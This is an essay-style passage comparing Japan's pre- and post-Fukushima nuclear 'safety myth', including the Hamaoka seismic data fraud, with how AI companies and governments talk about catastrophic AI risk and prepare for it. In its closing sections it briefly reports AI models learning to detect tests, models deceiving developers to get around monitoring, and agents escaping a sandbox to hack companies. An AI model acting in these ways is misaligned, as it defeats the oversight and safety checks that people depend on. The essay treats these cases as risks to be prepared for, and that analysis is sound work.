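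Tohoku Electric had the same regulators as TEPCO and belonged to the same lobby, so neither the safety myth nor Japanese culture made a disaster inevitable. But Tohoku Electric chose high ground for Onagawa before building the plant, when picking a safer site did not contradict anything it had told the neighbours. TEPCO's engineers, by contrast, wanted to add a wall to a plant that had been running, and officially safe, since the 1970s. The NSC's assumption about long blackouts also applied to Onagawa. That plant seems to have escaped because water did not reach most of its equipment, and its staff's ability to cope with a severe accident was never tested.

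Neglect is also common in countries that have no word for the safety myth. Downer writes that reports of weak regulation, operator error and corporate malpractice abound wherever there are nuclear plants and a free press. In July 2011 *The Wall Street Journal* described private emails at the American regulator showing that many US reactors were at risk from earthquakes their designers had not anticipated. The next month an earthquake in Virginia exceeded the design predictions for the North Anna plant.

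Downer mainly argues that experts abroad explained Fukushima in ways that protected their own industries. Some emphasised how rare the tsunami was, while others pointed to the age of the reactors or to NISA's place inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power. All of them implied that such an accident would not happen in their own countries. Experts had explained earlier accidents in similar ways. Soviet experts attributed the accident at Three Mile Island to inferior Western practices, and Western experts later said much the same about Soviet practices and Chernobyl.

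Downer also argues that nobody can be sure they have anticipated every danger to a plant, so showing that Fukushima was preventable does not show that nuclear accidents in general are. Any particular crime was avoidable too, but nobody concludes from that that crime will end. This is a good point, but national differences can still be real. American plants, for example, had the B.5.b measures, which Japanese plants lacked. Downer is more convincing about how assurances survive an accident. People who blame it on foreigners' failings have no reason to change what they say about their own plants.

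### Whether the myth ended

In 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the NSC. Its rules require plants to prepare for severe accidents, whereas the old system left this voluntary. Kazuto Suzuki nevertheless argues, in the closing chapter of the ten-year review, that Japan has acquired a "new safety myth". He says that the NRA still sets tasks for operators to complete, and that people believe a plant is proven safe once it passes because they assume the regulator has thought of everything.

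Suzuki grants that the new standards include defence in depth and treat an accident as possible. But even evacuation planning has become a matter of submitting a plan that passes, and a local government may be as helpless as in 2011 if something happens that its plan left out. Power company executives told the review that once a plant meets the requirements, neither the companies nor the NRA sees much need to go further.

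This belief is weaker than the old one, since a regulator that makes companies prepare for a meltdown can hardly call one impossible. Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's first chairman, also refused to give the guarantee that Suzuki describes. In July 2014, when the NRA found that the Sendai plant in southern Japan met its standards, Tanaka told reporters that he would not say the plant was safe. Others could still treat the approval as a guarantee.

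Suzuki blames the NRA's distance from the companies for making the problem worse, but Tanaka defended it in an interview for the ten-year review. Tanaka wanted all dialogue with the companies to be "fully open", because people would distrust closed meetings. He said that with the public watching, the companies "couldn't say anything peculiar". Suzuki replies that a company the public distrusts can hardly ask for a better rule in public, so the NRA misses useful proposals. He adds that, according to press reports, NRA members had settled a policy on volcanic ash in private before their public session.

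A scandal at the Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, has since raised doubts about the new system. Seismologists expect a huge earthquake there. The plant's owner, Chubu Electric Power, applied to restart one reactor in February 2014 and another in June 2015, and had to tell the NRA how violently the ground might shake. It said it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the set closest to the average.

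An investigation by outside lawyers found that employees had picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others to make it look average. At least 208 of the 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The investigators found that the manipulation had begun by 2012. A source told the Kyodo news agency that it may have begun after a 2009 earthquake shook another Hamaoka reactor beyond its design limits (The Mainichi's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026)).

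Senior managers at Chubu Electric dismissed warnings from whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The NRA suspended its review in December 2025, after a whistleblower's tip. In September 2026 the company announced it would withdraw both restart applications and its president and chairman would resign. It submitted an improvement plan to the government in November and announced penalties for seven former executives (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026).

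The employees who chose the waves don't seem to have acted on a belief that accidents were impossible. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* reported that the investigators found managers had made an early restart a key target and had harshly reprimanded the team over the slow review. The employees may have thought the plant was safe and the review a formality, but they could equally have suspected that honest figures would fail.

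Still, the case supports Suzuki's warning against treating a passed review as proof of safety, because the NRA was reviewing data that Chubu Electric had falsified. Tanaka's openness did not expose the falsification, which went undetected for more than a decade of review. But once the NRA knew, it stopped the review, which a captured regulator would not do. Chubu Electric says it will apply again.

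## Which claims about AI the warning fits

Hardly anyone seems to have applied the term *anzen shinwa* to AI, in Japanese or in English. Writers who compare AI with nuclear power more often recommend the nuclear industry as a model. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's safety framework before leaving the company, wants AI laboratories to copy the redundant layers of safeguards in aviation and nuclear power, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. AFP's *AIリスクに警鐘、航空業界や原子力発電所級の管理訴え オープンAI元社員* (2026) reported the same advice in Japanese. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, proposes that AI companies regulate themselves as the nuclear industry does. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton chose Chernobyl as his nuclear comparison, as Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"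 Caused by AI*.

### The nearest comparison

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the Japanese argument. It calls for the companies that build the most capable AI to document how they manage risk, and it compares a reactor meltdown with an AI system that escapes human control. It warns that these companies could repeat two habits of Japan's nuclear establishment before Fukushima, "automated decision making" and "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Its greatest concern is AI systems that a company uses only internally, where regulators cannot see them.

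Both phrases come from Juraku and Sugawara's *Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies* (2021), a study based on documents and interviews. The uncomfortable knowledge concerned earthquakes, tsunami and other dangers from outside the plant. In the 1990s some regulatory experts wanted power companies to include these in their probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how often combinations of failures would damage a reactor. Apart from some work on earthquakes after 2006, the companies did little.

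Juraku and Sugawara attribute this to how the existing estimates were used. Supporters of nuclear power cited them to back up the claim that the plants were "absolutely safe". One expert pointed out that the estimated accident frequency was a hundred to a thousand times lower than the proposed limits. He admitted that the estimates left out external events, but thought the margin was big enough to cover them. A fuller assessment might have exceeded the limits and ruined the argument, so it remained on the list of future work.

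The motive here is inferred, but in another of their examples officials gave the reason. After an earthquake hit the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, regulators and ministries discussed planning for a natural disaster that causes a nuclear one. They left the emergency plans as they were because, they said, changing them "might fuel unrest and misunderstanding of local residents".

Kierans and colleagues use the study a little loosely. It is mainly about Japan after Fukushima, and its point is that these habits survived the reforms. "Automated" here means using a number to settle a question so that nobody has to take responsibility for the answer, and has nothing to do with computers. In a talk about the same research, *Structural Ignorance in Nuclear Safety and Emergency Preparedness Controversies*, Juraku and Sugawara (2019) quote an official of the new regulator who told a public meeting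 that the worst-case release of radioactive material would be 4.7 terabecquerels, "clearly below the safety goals". The goal was 100 terabecquerels, and nobody was supposed to use it to justify the result of a particular assessment. Most of the experts Juraku and Sugawara interviewed knew about such flaws and excused them as a "first step" or something "to be improved later".

In one respect, the study is more useful than the safety myth for thinking about AI, because a company can overlook awkward knowledge without ever having promised complete safety.

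Research on nuclear lessons for AI has mostly dealt with subjects other than the safety myth. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and argues that a comparison can teach what to avoid even when two technologies differ a lot. But the failures in the review are mainly diplomatic and military, such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Hatz calls the works on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic" because they treat nuclear safety rules as proven rules that AI regulators can adapt. The discussion does not cover Fukushima.

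Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors, discusses "comforting myths" about AI in UniSC's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, but does not compare AI to nuclear power. Two of the myths are that human-level AI is just science fiction and that today's systems are too stupid to be hard to control. Governments and the public hold these opinions, but nobody gave them to the neighbours of a data centre in exchange for permission to build it. The Japanese belief was so hard to correct because it was part of such an exchange.

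### Sorting the claims

On the account reconstructed earlier, a guarantee blocks preparation when four conditions hold: it is categorical, acceptance of the technology depends on it, a safeguard would contradict it, and people leave out the safeguard for that reason. Only the claim that a severe AI failure *cannot happen* clearly meets the first condition. Someone who says that a failure is *unlikely* can still plan for one. The claim that *present models are low-risk, on stated evidence*, is weaker still, because it does not cover the next model and better evidence can overturn it.

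President Trump's statements come closest to a categorical denial. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. It would be awkward to set up an emergency programme for something he had called a hoax, so the third condition also seems to be met. But on 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.

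A safety guarantee can only discourage precautions if the person who gave it minds contradicting it, and Trump doesn't seem to. He also has another motive for opposing strict regulation, competition with China, which he states openly. Officials below him could still hesitate to prepare for something he has called a hoax. That would be much closer to what happened in Japan, but showing it would take evidence from inside the agencies.

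In *Aren’t AI risks being downplayed too much?* (2025), the national newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun accused the Japanese government of playing down the risks of AI in the outline of a plan to make Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country". The newspaper was concerned about fraud, fake sexual images of children, and unemployment, none of which resembles a nuclear meltdown. The government had not denied these dangers. Officials acknowledged in the outline that many people were uneasy about the risks, but the newspaper thought they proposed too little to deal with them. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's survey of research fields, *研究開発の俯瞰報告書* (2026), even lists uncontrollable behaviour and superintelligence among the risks of AI.

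Public acceptance of AI in Japan doesn't seem to depend on a guarantee either. *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (Tanibe, 2026) found that more people expected AI's progress to do good than harm, yet the most common worry was about risks nobody had anticipated. People can evidently accept a technology while expecting unpleasant surprises from it. The Yomiuri editorial also makes the opposite assumption to the nuclear industry's, warning that the public will reject AI if the government plays down the risks.

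Some people doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe but still want to prepare for one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that "we can and should remain in control of", and argue that this needs no drastic intervention. They also recommend resilience, which means building up society's ability to absorb harm before it occurs. Their optimism may be mistaken, but preparing for an accident would not embarrass them, because they already recommend doing so.

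Other sceptics are blunter. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story the AI industry itself has imposed, and Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill each other. Neither writer runs an AI company or regulates one, whereas in Japan the people giving the assurances would also have had to pay for safety equipment such as pumps.

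### Developers who warn about their own product

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe. This is a serious objection to applying the Japanese warning to them. Kayser-Bril (2026) writes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that the nuclear industry "always minimized the risk", while AI executives do the opposite.

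Senior people at AI companies have often warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and it is hard to imagine the president of TEPCO doing the same about nuclear power in 2010. Franzen reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that AI might be able to take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. *AI apocalypse now?* (Muldowney, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a global slowdown and that OpenAI's Sam Altman then did the same.

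Kayser-Bril suspects that AI executives talk about future dangers to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Muldowney reports a similar suspicion that they want to shape the rules for their own industry. The objection holds whether or not the executives are sincere, because a company that has told the public its product might kill them can write an emergency plan without contradicting itself.

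Not everyone in the AI industry warns about the technology. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training advanced AI, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about it, and compared it to a microwave oven. His claim is about as reassuring as anything the Japanese power companies said, but it does not meet the condition about dependence, because Nvidia's customers do not buy chips on the strength of a promise from Huang that AI is harmless.

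A better reply to the objection is that people can admit a danger and still act as if it did not exist. After Tokaimura, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission gave up the slogan of absolute safety but kept assuming that plants did not need to plan for long blackouts. AI developers could admit that some future system might be catastrophic and still be complacent about their current ones.

The two attitudes are compatible. Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk when giving the estimate of more than 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The danger may lie with more capable systems, so this view isn't necessarily complacent. Whether it is depends on how good the evidence about current models is and whether outsiders can check it.

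Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows both the strength and the weakness of such checks. METR, an independent evaluator, criticised the report in November for understating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In Japan, the public learned only after the accident who had written the justification for ignoring long blackouts. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's separate assessment of the speed-up, because that evidence could help other developers work faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the assessment. The disagreement was about the pace of research, and an error about that pace does not by itself show that the models were dangerous.

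Companies might also come to treat a finished safety framework as proof of safety, as some people in Japan treat a nuclear plant's completed regulatory "homework". Japan Today reported that after a White House meeting in autumn 2026, AI executives promised internal controls and outside analysts, both easy to mark as done, instead of government rules.

Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 product launches, but he evidently does not regard such paperwork as proof of safety. He wrote that OpenAI's working environment was "no place to grow artificial minds" that might outsmart people, and warned that models are getting better at detecting when someone is testing them. If so, a passed test may show little about how a model behaves in use. Robinson's account shows that a company can have a safety framework and still be careless. It doesn't show that his former colleagues believed the framework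 had made them safe, as they may have been in a hurry.

### How prepared anyone is

Some preparation for severe AI failures exists. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign the part on safety and security agree to report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

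A lot depends on what counts as an incident. One of the works in Hatz's review sensibly advises developers to decide this in advance, but Japan's Science and Technology Agency had done that too. Its definition of an "incident" required death or injury, so a sodium fire at the Monju reactor was classed as an "occurrence". SB 53, as signed, counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, so the gap is smaller than the one at Monju.

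Both sets of rules are mainly about telling an authority what went wrong. They do much less to settle what hospitals, banks or the public should do next, and Japan neglected this kind of emergency planning more than any other layer of protection. Governments have started to practice their response. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a four-hour exercise with companies, based on a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. The exercise was a modest start, and because it dealt with an attack on an AI system, it was poor practice for responding to an attack carried out by one.

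A good plan for AI is harder to specify. Engineers knew before 2011 how a reactor core melts, so they could work out what batteries, pumps and evacuation routes a plan needed. They also had decades of experience running reactors and several accidents to study. The AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* quotes a nuclear specialist named Guerra, who says that nuclear energy is safe partly because "we spend a lot of time learning from the things that go wrong".

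Nobody has a comparable description of how a catastrophic AI failure would unfold, and the operating record is short. That record now includes a 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment and hacked several companies, as Tidy (2026) reported for the BBC in *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over*. Kierans and colleagues concede that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe "can seem unclear" for AI compared with nuclear energy. Governments have also yet to agree on acceptable levels of risk for AI, whereas societies settled on them for nuclear systems during the Cold War, as Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) note in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*.

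A missing AI plan is therefore weaker evidence of a safety myth than a missing manual for venting a reactor. But uncertainty doesn't excuse the lack of measures that would help whatever the cause of the trouble, as batteries would have at Fukushima. For AI, these include being able to shut a model down quickly or run a hospital for a week without it.

The people who complain about poor preparation mostly blame problems that could arise even if nobody had promised that AI is safe. Robinson blames "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". Bhardwaj describes the companies as hostages of one another, because each feels compelled to follow when a rival pushes ahead. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former counterterrorism official uses the 9/11 commission's phrase "failure of imagination" to describe the inability to connect visible warning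 signs. Resisting speed and competition also costs money, so these explanations overlap.

Much of the fear that held back Japanese companies was about lawsuits, and an AI company's lawyers might likewise advise against writing down a danger that a plaintiff could later quote. Kierans and colleagues think the law creates the opposite incentive. They cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. On this reasoning, a company that documents its precautions is safer in court than one that omits them because everyone else does. The argument seems right for a developer that has always admitted the risk, but it would be less reassuring to one that had told a judge its model could not do any harm.
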